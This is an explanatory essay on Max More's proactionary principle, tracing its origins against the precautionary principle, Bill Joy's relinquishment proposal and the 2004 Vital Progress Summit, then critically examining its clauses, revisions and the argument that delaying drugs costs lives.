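# The proactionary principle: a transhumanist alternative to precaution

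## What was the precautionary principle, and why did the extropians oppose it?

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding about new technology. Max More, a British-born philosopher, first drafted it in 2004, after an online summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation he had helped to found. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. Under More's rule, people may innovate freely unless somebody can justify stopping them, and the good a technology would have done counts against stopping it. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a late draft he posted to the institute's mailing list, More offered the rule as a replacement for the precautionary principle. Much of his text is hard to follow without knowing that older rule and what the people on the mailing list hoped technology would do for them.

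### Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle is the idea that people may, or should, take protective measures against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, traces it to German air-pollution law of the 1970s and the term *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which also translates as "foresight principle". The principle was a response to bad experiences with substances such as lead and asbestos. Refiners added lead to petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s, and researchers have since linked heavy exposure to brain damage in children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators did not act on the danger of asbestos because they lacked scientific proof linking it to lung disease, and by the time they had proof it was often too late to prevent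 the damage.

Since the early 1990s, nearly every international treaty on environmental protection has included some form of the precautionary principle. The European Union put it into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 without defining it, and there is still no agreed definition. Two formulations are common, and they differ enough that a person could readily accept one and strongly object to the other.

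The milder one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that, faced with "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. States were to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor, the remedy costs too much, or the country is poor.

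The stronger version came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The organisers' account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), lists 32 participants, including scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists from the United States, Canada and Europe. They agreed that whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also agreed that the person proposing the activity, not the public, should carry the burden of proof. The Rio text was a pledge by states, but the Wingspread group also addressed companies, communities and individuals, and wanted precaution in "all human endeavors".

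Versions of the principle differ in four ways, and one is how bad the feared harm has to be. Rio's version applies to "serious or irreversible" harm, while Wingspread's applies to harm of any size, so on a literal reading it would cover a new kitchen knife. The Wingspread group would presumably reply that nobody reads it so literally, but its wording sets no minimum. Versions also differ in how much evidence they require. Bourguignon quotes two declarations by ministers of the North Sea countries. In 1987 they accepted that they might have to control dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act even where there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link".

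Versions of the principle also differ over whether cost counts. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, while the Wingspread participants left cost out, although they wanted decision makers to consider the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. Even Rio's condition may be weaker than it looks. Bourguignon defines a cost-effectiveness analysis as one in which officials first set an acceptable level of risk and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. If the Rio governments meant this, nobody has to work out what people lose when a useful technology never arrives.

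An example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, shows how much this can matter. A lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Put that harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Scientists are split between three opinions: the iron will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or the lake will die whatever anyone does. Under these opinions, adding the iron scores −5, −5 and −17 respectively, and leaving the lake alone scores −12, 0 and −12.

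Somebody who chooses the option with the mildest worst case (a rule decision theorists call maximin) leaves the lake alone, since −12 is better than −17. Somebody who wants to minimise regret, meaning the gap between what happened and the best that could have happened had they chosen differently, adds the iron. Adding it can leave a gap of at most 5, while doing nothing can leave a gap of 7 if the iron would have worked. Careful people can therefore make opposite decisions about the same lake. Hansson thinks leaving it alone is the precautionary choice, while two other writers on the subject, Chisholm and Clarke, prefer the regret rule, partly because it gives some weight to benefits forgone.

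The remaining question, who has to prove what, has caused the most trouble in the long run. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Say a tenant moves out of a flat and the landlord finds a wine stain on the carpet, but neither of them took photographs when the tenancy began. The tenant gets the deposit back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant spilled the wine, but the landlord keeps it if the tenant has to prove that the stain was already there.

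A new solvent stays on sale during safety studies if a regulator must show that it is dangerous, but stays off the shelves if the manufacturer must show that it is safe. The Science and Environmental Health Network explained the Wingspread demand in these terms. It said that existing methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt, and that when something went wrong, the injured had the difficult job of proving which product was responsible. The group wanted to reverse this. Who bears the burden of proof matters most for new technologies, because there is the least evidence about them.

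Bourguignon sorts interpretations of the precautionary principle into three grades. On the minimal reading, which is roughly that of the Rio Declaration, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. On the median reading, uncertainty justifies action. On the maximal reading, authorities must restrict an activity until somebody proves that it poses no hazard. The Wingspread statement leans toward this last reading because it puts the burden of proof on the proponent. By Bourguignon's account, most experts do not think the principle requires bans or a reversed burden of proof. The version that most alarms opponents therefore has identifiable supporters, but most specialists would not recognise it as the rule.

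### The extropians

In the late summer of 1988, More and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. They used the word as the opposite of entropy, a metaphor for growth, order and vitality. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, the first issue covered topics from life extension and space travel to machine intelligence and "uploading", the hoped-for transfer of a human mind to a computer. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The readers called themselves extropians. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) introduced them to readers of the British newspaper *The Observer* as Californian optimists who wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air.

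The first of the seven principles in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) includes "an indefinite lifespan" among its aims, and More thought it absurd to meekly accept a natural limit to life. Most people regard ageing as part of how things are, and for them slower medical research is a pity. Someone who regards ageing as a disease that research will one day cure sees a ten-year delay as ten years of deaths, and may expect to be among the dead. On this view caution kills people, and it is hard to justify placing the burden of proof on those trying to prevent the deaths.

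The other source of hostility was political. Early versions of More's principles included "spontaneous order", a libertarian term for the order that arises when nobody is in charge. He later replaced it with "open society", meaning free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, but he remained suspicious of planners. In the 1998 text he rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" because he thought no group of experts could understand an economy and society made up of people as complicated as themselves. He wanted progress to come from many voluntary experiments running side by side. A regulator who can hold up a technology until its makers prove it harmless has more or less the kind of control he opposed.

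The same document shows that the extropians were not simply reckless. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and he called extropians radical in intent but cautious in approach, because changes to complex systems have unplanned consequences. It is unclear how far this clause would restrain anyone, since he ended the sentence about careful development by refusing to "stifle evolutionary advancement" and gave no hint of what to do when the two conflict. He kept the caution in the last revision of *Principles of Extropy* before the summit (More, 2003), where he also renamed his action-based optimism "proaction".

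The extropians argued over all this on their mailing list. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden, was among its more thoughtful regulars in the 1990s. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who would chair the 2004 summit, took part, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a small organisation called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later became one of the best-known advocates of halting advanced AI. In November 2000, members were considering tighter rules for admitting newcomers. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Extropians Mailing List*, objected that the rules would kill the list, since its main use was as "a de facto major rendezvous point for futurists", which was also the first reason he was still there. He was still on the list five years later, when More posted his nearly finished principle for comment. Yudkowsky (2005) replied critically within six hours,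 in *The Proactionary Principle*.

### Bill Joy's proposal

A moratorium halts the development or use of a technology for a set time or until a condition is met. For example, field trials of a modified crop might be barred until five years of laboratory results are in. Relinquishment means deliberately giving up a whole line of technology, with no expectation of resuming it, because people judge it too dangerous.

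The word reached the extropians through Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). He thought these differed from earlier technologies because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single self-copying machine or organism can become many and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, which put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

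He considered the alternatives and rejected them. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant not developing technologies that were too dangerous and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

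Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without conditions, because such weapons take enormous effort to create and are then easy for others to copy. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He acknowledged that governments could keep military weapons work in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Checking that everyone had stopped would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He also warned against pursuing "near immortality", a goal many extropians held, without considering how far it raised the risk of extinction.

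The extropians were annoyed. A list member writing that June, in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), said the list had harshly criticized Joy and was disappointed that most of the 85 readers whose replies *Wired* had printed were generally favourable. A year later, in *Relinquish JXTA*, the programmer Hal Finney (2001) was still making fun of the idea, summarizing it as a proposal that people not develop these technologies "and meditate to achieve inner peace instead".

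More's formal answer, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), made two arguments. The first was that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military uses, and the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. The second was that if only responsible people gave up the work, the knowledge would pass to the hateful and the authoritarian, so open societies should speed up and build defences. More did accept what the inventor Ray Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers avoid particular dangerous designs. One proposal was to build nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient rare in nature. He also conceded that a runaway superintelligence, an AI greatly exceeding the best humans in practically every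 field, was a danger that needed more thought.

The second part was moral. Billions of people were suffering from things that these technologies might cure, and More thought no plausible ethics could justify letting that continue. Joy feared extinction, and More replied that he saw it happening every day, one person at a time, and called ageing and death a "serial extinction". He then went further than his case required, writing that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice for anyone who valued the free search for knowledge and progress. New evidence about the dangers would not by itself change the mind of someone who holds that view.

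More did not describe Joy's proposal fairly. He read it as a call to give up all three fields "and all associated fields", and objected that it would stop the progress behind implants that were restoring hearing and sight. Joy had written of relinquishing "certain" technologies, and thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But Joy never offered a test for telling tolerable projects from intolerable ones, which left his proposal open to a broad reading like More's.

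Joy feared what is now usually called an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Existential Risks* as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A conventional world war would not count, because humanity could eventually recover from it. By the same reasoning, ageing would not count either, because the species survives even though nearly everyone dies of it. More's phrase "serial extinction" uses one word for two different kinds of loss.

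Not everyone on the list shared his confidence. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an early reaction to Joy's essay, a member wrote that extropians would certainly oppose a world of mindless "grey goo", where self-copying machines had devoured everything, but could accept that humanity might change beyond recognition and even become non-biological. Some went further and did not mind if human-made machines replaced people altogether. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable.

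By 2004 at least one sympathiser had stopped distinguishing relinquishment from precaution. *The Proactionary Principle*, an item on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer healthy lives, described relinquishment as "the path of the precautionary principle" and blamed it for millions of avoidable deaths from disease and ageing. The description is at least arguable for the maximal reading of the principle, but it fits Rio poorly. Under Rio, a government could license all three of Joy's technologies, provided it did not use scientific doubt as a reason to delay affordable protection against serious environmental damage.

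## What does the proactionary principle say, and how did it change?

### The Vital Progress Summit

In October 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on what healthy people might do with biotechnology. Its main chapters dealt with the wish for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. The chairman, Leon Kass, was uneasy about all four. In his covering letter, he told Bush that people want longer lives, but "not at the cost of living carelessly or shallowly".

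In the closing chapter of its report, the President's Council on Bioethics considered a technology that would give its users three more healthy decades. The members found it hard to object to one person using it. But if everyone used it, the harm to society might outweigh the benefit to each person. One danger was a society run by elders "still young in body but old and tired in outlook". Given how extropians saw ageing, this argument would have upset most of them.

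The Extropy Institute answered with an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, which ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. In a press release the day before it opened, the Extropy Institute (2004) called the Council's report, *Beyond Therapy*, "ultraconservative" and promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the use of the precautionary principle to turn people against medicine and biotechnology. The institute had therefore chosen a name and reached a conclusion before the discussion began. Part of the name dated from the institute's 2001 conference, where Natasha Vita-More gave a talk introducing a "Progress Action Coalition", or "Pro-Act".

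Keynote participants wrote statements, a group of "catalyst" participants debated them, and everyone else could comment. The institute hoped to produce a concise reply to the precautionary principle, a statement of policy and values to set against the Council's, and eventually teaching materials.

The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page lists thirteen keynote participants, including Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, the Cambridge ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, and Robert Freitas, who had written a book on medical uses of nanotechnology. The list also includes Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology; Michael West, who ran a biotechnology company; and Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. They were allies, and some had careers in the technologies at issue, so the summit was more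 like a drafting meeting than a debate.

Kurzweil (2004) wrote *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* to answer *Beyond Therapy*, but he argued mostly with Bill Joy and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had said technology was like beer, in that one is good but eight will almost certainly leave you with regrets. Kurzweil replied that too much suffering remained for people to stop now. Like More in his answer to Joy, he expected that if governments abandoned whole fields, the work would pass to the least responsible people. He thought programmers had largely contained software viruses because knowledge of how they worked was widely available, and he wanted the same approach for biology and nanotechnology, with society keeping its defences at least a step ahead of the threats. He also believed a college laboratory could already make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear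 weapons, and he called "unfriendly" AI the most daunting challenge.

The institute's two targets had less in common than its press release implied. The precautionary principle deals with harms that science has not yet established. The Council listed safety among its concerns, but its members thought the larger questions would remain even if every technique were safe. For example, a drug that made children docile could pass all its trials and still be a bad thing for parents to want. No risk assessment can settle that question. The Council also said it was not "suggesting legislative or regulatory measures", although in its last chapter it hoped that industry and the public would find ways to "monitor and regulate" these uses.

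More (2004), in *Caution and the Way Forward*, argued that the two did belong together. He saw the same "deep metaphysical and existential anxiety" about technological change in Kass, in the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and in the more extreme users of the precautionary principle. He may have been right about their motives, but that would not answer Kass's question about which goals are worth pursuing. The principle More wrote after the summit does not answer it either. It is a rule for weighing risks and benefits, and it competes with the precautionary principle.

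### The clauses

More had released a first version for public comment by May 2004, when the website Fight Aging! quoted More's short statement in full. The statement begins with the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". From this More drew several instructions for anyone considering a restriction, then expanded them into seven factors.

Most of the factors correspond to a fault he found in the precautionary principle. He thought its users assume the worst case, neglect established dangers, treat regulation as harmless and ignore a technology's benefits. He distinguished weak versions of the principle from strong ones and noted that the Rio Declaration mentions cost, but still concluded that all versions were "systematically skewed against economic and technological progress". The charge of always assuming the worst seems hard to apply to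 the Rio text, which only stops governments from using one excuse for delay.

More wrote that because freedom to innovate is valuable, the burden of proof belongs to those who propose restrictions, and all proposed restrictions should be closely scrutinised. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) compares More's rule to a trial in which a technology is innocent until proven guilty, and precaution to one in which it is guilty until proven innocent. A criminal court has a jury and a standard of proof, but More did not say who decides whether the case for a restriction has succeeded, or how strong the evidence must be. A regulator could therefore restrict a technology on fairly modest evidence and still claim to be following the principle.

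More also didn't fully justify his "therefore". Clean water is highly valuable too, and by the same reasoning the burden would fall on anyone who might pollute it. His argument needs a further premise, that wrongly stopping innovations does more harm overall than wrongly allowing them. He clearly believed this, arguing that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, they would have had no chlorinated water, no X-rays and no travel beyond walking distance. But he chose only technologies that turned out well, and a fair test would also include harmful ones such as leaded petrol and asbestos.

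Max More wanted decision makers to judge risks by "available science, not popular perception" and to allow for common biases in reasoning. One of his examples was Alar, a chemical that regulates the growth of apples. It left the market in 1989 after what he considered a misinformed public outcry about cancer.

This is good advice where there is plenty of scientific evidence. With a new technology there may be very little, and somebody still has to decide what to do. Since the burden of proof lies with the people who want a restriction, a lack of evidence favours the technology. The regulators who were slow to act on asbestos could have cited this clause in their defence. Max More would probably have objected, since in a later version he denied that anyone needs full scientific certainty before acting, though he did not say how much certainty is enough.

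More gave precedence to "known and proven threats" to health and the environment because a society has limited money and attention, and whatever it spends on speculative dangers is not available for fighting infection or hunger. This reasoning suits a health ministry dividing up a budget better than it suits a licensing decision, where a company pays for the safety tests and cancelling them would not fund any vaccines. More's partial answer was that regulation slows the economy, and people in poorer countries tend to be less healthy. That effect is plausible but much less direct than taking money out of a budget.

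He left "hypothetical" undefined. Engineers can estimate the chance that a new type of dam will fail even though none has failed yet, and it is unclear whether he would count that risk as hypothetical.

The proactionary principle calls for treating natural and technological risks equally. A chemical has the same effects whether a plant or a factory made it. More cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who had shown that nearly all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, while the public mostly fears synthetic ones. More (2006) later complained that people apply precaution to human-made things but never to viruses, floods or hurricanes.

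This clause mattered a great deal to the extropians, because ageing is a natural risk and kills most people who escape the others. Anyone judging an anti-ageing drug would have to weigh its side effects against ageing itself. The clause is not quite as even-handed as its name, though, because More warned against "underweighting natural risks and overweighting human-technological risks" but not against the opposite mistake.

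**Lost opportunities.** Decision makers should estimate what people lose when they abandon a technology, and should count the costs and risks of whatever replaces it. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers will either use something else, with dangers of its own, or lose more of the crop. According to More, campaigners against pesticide residues overlooked the chance that restrictions would raise cancer rates, presumably because people would eat less fruit and vegetables if they became more expensive. He also wanted the estimate to include "widely distributed effects". A ban that costs ten million people a few dollars each is easy to overlook, since none of them has much reason to complain. This clause counts a ban's lost benefits as harm, and it is the sharpest difference between More's rule and the Wingspread statement, which left cost out.

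### When More would accept a restriction

More did not rule out regulation. He ended version 1.0 by asking people to let a thousand flowers bloom, but also to "inspect the flowers for signs of infestation and weed as necessary". Holbrook and Briggle extend the image to say that precaution means inspecting the seeds before sowing, whereas More would do most of the inspecting once something has grown. They consider this a difference of degree, because More never recommended acting in total ignorance. Followers of both principles gather some knowledge before acting but disagree about how much is enough.

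Under More's test, decision makers should consider restricting an activity only if its possible impact has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, they should discount the impact according to the "feasibility of adapting to the adverse effects". If a restriction still looks justified, its extent should be proportional to the probable effects.

Suppose a new pesticide has a one in five chance of killing the fish in streams beside the fields, causing $10 million of damage a year. Both the chance and the damage are presumably significant, so a regulator may consider a restriction. The expected loss is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. Because the pesticide also saves $3 million of crops, the regulator discounts this loss by the share that farmers could prevent. If leaving an unsprayed strip along each bank would prevent three-quarters of the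 damage, the expected loss falls to $500,000. A ban would be disproportionate because it would lose $3 million of crops to prevent $500,000 of expected damage. The regulator could allow the pesticide and require the strip.

More applied the discount to any feasible adaptation, whether or not anyone adapts. A regulator could reduce the expected loss to $500,000 because farmers are able to leave an unsprayed strip, then decide that no rule is necessary, even though the farmers might still spray right up to the water.

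The threshold has a different problem, which is that it can exclude rare but very large disasters. Take a product with a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, fifty times that of the undiscounted pesticide, but a one in a million chance is not "significant" in the ordinary sense, so the case would fail at the first step. In his short statement, More told people to favour measures in proportion to "the probability and magnitude of impacts", so a very large magnitude could make up for a small probability. The two passages can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about rare disasters. In his reply to More's 2005 draft, Yudkowsky raised the extreme case, a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

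Even where a harm is likely, More preferred to handle side effects through "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". His model was the common law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause, and more heavily liable for those they could have foreseen. He compared the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction that nobody had to win in court. When Fight Aging! published More's critique, a reader named Stephen Gordon supplied the formula Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Hand compared the burden of preventing a harm (B) with the probability of the harm (P) times the loss (L). If B is greater than P × L, it is reasonable to accept the risk. For example, if a $500 valve would remove a one in a thousand chance of a $200,000 fire, P × L is $200, so leaving the valve out is not negligent. Gordon added that the formula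 only provides a framework for argument, since people will disagree about the numbers.

Liability applies after an injury, and someone has to prove who caused it. The organisers of the Wingspread meeting had complained about how hard this was for the injured. More's preference for compensation therefore depends on courts being able to establish who caused an injury, which his opponents thought they did badly.

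In 2006 More suggested other substitutes for legal restriction, including industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards on companies, and pressure from ethical investment funds. He doubted that regulation would help much against military or terrorist uses of nanotechnology, because terrorists would not submit their devices to the Food and Drug Administration for approval. But he accepted that agencies might be involved, and wanted them to use his principle when they were. He thought the question was often how to go ahead, including how well to test and plan, rather than whether to go ahead at all.

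The last factor in version 1.0 is an order of priorities for choosing among restrictions:

- risks to "human and other intelligent life" come before risks to other species;
- non-lethal threats to human health come before threats limited to the environment, "within reasonable limits";
- immediate threats come before distant ones;
- more certain threats come before less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent impacts before transient ones.

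"Other intelligent life" presumably included the enhanced and artificial minds the extropians expected. The other priorities are those of ordinary triage in a hospital or relief agency, but they can conflict, and More did not explain how to resolve the conflicts. For example, the slow loss of a region's soil is distant and irreversible, while a week of smog is immediate and transient.

The instruction about certainty is also muddled. More told decision makers to choose the measure with the best expected result by dealing with "more certain" threats first, but these can conflict. The expected cost of a threat is its probability multiplied by its size, so a certain loss of $1 million has an expected cost of $1 million, and a one in ten chance of losing $100 million has an expected cost of $10 million. If both threats cost the same to prevent, preventing the second gives the better expected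 result, but a rule that puts certainty first would have decision makers prevent the first.

### Five versions

More kept revising the principle for nearly a decade. Version 1.2 came out in July 2005. That November he posted the near-final draft to the mailing list, saying that the principle was now central to a book he was halfway through writing. He published another revision, *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, on his blog (More, 2008). In a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology he edited with Vita-More, he cut the list to five "Pro-Actions" (More and Vita-More, 2013).

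| Version | Parts | Main changes | Burden of proof on those who want restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2004 | Seven factors | Starting point | Yes |
| 1.2, 29 July 2005 | Ten components, though More announced nine | New: decision procedure, openness, simplicity, a trigger to revisit decisions | Yes |
| Draft, 8 November 2005 | Ten | New: "Respect Tradeoffs" and systems thinking. Triage moves into the order of priorities | Yes |
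| March 2008 | Ten | New: narrowest effective restriction, a limit on how late to revisit. Gone: priority of intelligent life over other species | Yes |
| 2013 | Five | New: liability and restitution. Gone: priority of human health over the environment | Yes, in the preamble |

The largest change came with version 1.2. In 2004 More had listed what people must do "when restrictive measures are proposed", so only proposed restrictions triggered duties. In 2005 he wrote of responsibilities for those deciding "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies", so a company planning to launch a product also had to assess risks and opportunities. He also changed the order of priorities from a guide to choosing among restrictions to a guide to choosing among ways of dealing with unwanted side effects, including restriction.

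More gave these people a procedure to follow. Instead of merely allowing for bias, they had to publish their forecasting method, choose "disinterested experts", appoint a devil's advocate and submit to review panels. They also had to consider all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and use methods no more complex than necessary. They had to take account of everyone the decision might affect and keep the process open to them.

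This fits a little awkwardly with More's earlier politics, since in 1998 he had rejected control by "self-proclaimed experts" and now he wanted experts at the centre of the process, although only to advise and forecast. He did not say who would certify that they were disinterested, which is difficult in a new field where most people who understand a technology are working on it. Hal Finney raised a different doubt, about the forecasting advice, when he replied to More's November draft. He thought some of it amounted to imagining scenarios and judging their likely outcomes, a method whose usefulness the list had been debating the month before. By 2013 More was recommending reference-class forecasting, which bases predictions on how similar cases turned out. It is unclear whether Finney influenced that recommendation.

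The other addition in version 1.2 was a trigger for revisiting decisions. Max More set the trigger "far enough in the future that conditions may have changed significantly". This gives a minimum wait but no maximum, so a regulator could license a product, schedule the review for thirty years later and still comply. The 2008 wording closes this gap by requiring a review "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action". The clause covers decisions to restrict as well as to permit, so a ban or moratorium would need a review date to comply.

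In the November 2005 draft, More asked decision makers to recognise that people hold different values and to let them make their own tradeoffs "whenever feasible". This suits a risky medicine, where the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. It helps much less with a factory upwind of a town, because the residents cannot each choose how much smoke to breathe.

He also demoted triage, the rule that proven threats take precedence over hypothetical ones. It had been a separate component in version 1.2, but in the draft it became the fourth of five criteria for ranking measures against side effects. Anyone worried about dangers that have not happened yet should prefer the later wording, although it still puts such dangers behind proven ones.

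The 2008 revision mostly tightened the wording. It said that officials who restrict a technology should do so "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective", and that the tradeoffs people make for themselves should be "reasonable, informed" ones. More also wrote some short forms for people who would not read all ten components. The shortest was "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open", which leaves out the principle's test for restrictions and its order of priorities.

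By 2013 More had dropped simplicity from the list of components, perhaps because there were now only five, and added restitution, under which whoever is responsible for a harm, whether producer or user, should bear the cost and make amends quickly. He argued that prohibition rarely works and that when it does people lose the benefits, so he preferred warnings and narrower uses. For example, a drug that causes birth defects may be very valuable to patients who are not pregnant. He also asked organisations to keep tracking products after testing and to treat everyday use as a continuing large-scale experiment. In the same chapter he briefly discussed risks of human extinction, including from AI, and thought people should take them seriously without obsessing over them.

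More never moved the burden of proof in any of these revisions. In 2006 he described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". That is a defensible description of how he wanted people to weigh evidence, but it is not true when the evidence is inconclusive, because then the restriction fails and the technology goes ahead.

In the 2013 chapter, More went further, writing that the greater the uncertainty, "the less justification there is for major policy changes". The governments at Rio had agreed not to use uncertainty as a reason for postponing protection, and More was now using it as a reason against large new measures. He had always accused the precautionary principle of favouring the status quo, but an official in a country that already restricts a technology heavily could quote his sentence as a reason to keep the restrictions.

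## Why does the principle count a moratorium as a harm?

More counts a moratorium as a harm because some people would have been better off, or still alive, if the technology had arrived sooner. He argues that keeping a good drug off the market has victims, just as selling a bad one does, and he thinks whoever wants to keep it off should answer for them. He reached this view through six charges against the precautionary principle. He drew much of the material for them from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, and Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

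### The six charges

More published the charges in the 2004 draft and barely changed them in 2005. He accused people who apply the precautionary principle of

- assuming the worst case;
- losing sight of established dangers to health, especially natural ones;
- assuming that restrictions never do any harm;
- ignoring the benefits of technology and favouring nature over humanity;
- wrongly putting the burden of proof on innovators, and portraying them as reckless;
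- discarding the common law's more balanced approach to risk.

More's case for counting a moratorium as a harm rests mostly on his complaint that precaution assumes the worst about a new technology but no harm from restricting it. An official who imagines the worst a new pesticide could do, but assumes nothing will happen if farmers go without it, will favor nearly any ban. An official who assumed the worst on both sides, with poisoned rivers from the pesticide and failed harvests without it, would be more pessimistic but would still have to compare the two.

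More gave examples of harm from precaution in a draft chapter of his book, which he posted on his blog in instalments ending with *Perils, Part 6* (2010). In the late 1980s campaigners were warning that chlorinated drinking water caused cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had published reports alleging a link. Peruvian officials, facing a budget crisis, cited the reports and stopped chlorinating the water in many parts of the country. Cholera returned in 1991, and over the next five years it made 800,000 Peruvians ill and killed 6,000. More acknowledged that the water system was already decaying and said the cancer scare gave officials a "handy excuse" to do something that suited them anyway, so the scare was probably only part of the cause.

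He now drew on Wildavsky for his older argument that regulation damages health by making people poorer, and put the harm at one extra death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost. At that rate, a rule costing $10 billion a year would cause about 1,400 deaths a year, and its supporters would have to show that it saved more lives than that. The figure is doubtful because illness also makes people poor, so a correlation between wealth and health exaggerates how much money improves health. The same reasoning would also attribute a death to any company that wasted $7.25 million on a failed product.

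More's comparison of precaution with a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before a full trial, draws heavily on Kazman. The only footnote in More's 2004 and 2005 texts cites Kazman's lecture *Better Never?* (2003), which develops the comparison in more detail. Anyone who wants an injunction must meet a high standard of proof, and if they lose at trial, they are responsible for the damage the injunction did. A regulator who bans a product as a precaution faces neither condition. A company that sells a harmful drug can expect lawsuits, but nobody compensates the families of patients who died waiting for a good one.

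Kazman's account of the common law also raises a difficulty for More. The old rule excused the owner of a previously gentle dog for its first bite, because the owner had had no warning. Somebody who walked a lion down the street was liable from the first bite, however careful they had been. Kazman mentions in passing that many municipal codes now prohibit owning a lion. The law he admired and the rules that have partly replaced it both treat some activities much more severely than others, and people who argue over a new technology are often disagreeing about which kind of activity it is.

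### Deaths from delayed drugs

*Better Never?* does not count the people who died because of caution. Kazman had tried to count them around 1990, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. He began with the announcements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. If a drug the agency has just approved will start saving lives tomorrow, he asked, how many people died yesterday waiting for it?

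A drug regulator can make two mistakes, approving a harmful drug or delaying a good one. Both kill people, but only the first is likely to end a regulator's career. When a harmful drug reaches the market, its victims, newspapers and Congress can often find out what happened. Patients who die because a drug has not been approved seldom know that it exists. Kazman quoted Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, who said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Max More repeated the quotation in his own chapter.

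AIDS was the exception, and it is good evidence for Kazman's explanation. Unlike most patients with other fatal diseases, AIDS patients were organised, and they knew which drugs were in testing. In October 1988 activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get. It had already approved AZT, then the only AIDS drug, in a record 107 days, when the average review took more than two years.

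Kazman then estimated how many people died because of the delays. Streptokinase dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. American hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, and 9% of them, or 63,000, died there. Since streptokinase cut such deaths by 18%, Kazman calculated that it could have saved about 11,000 people a year, or 22,000 over the two years the FDA spent on the application. For misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers in people who take a lot of aspirin and similar painkillers, he estimated 8,000 to 15,000 deaths during a review of nine and a half months.

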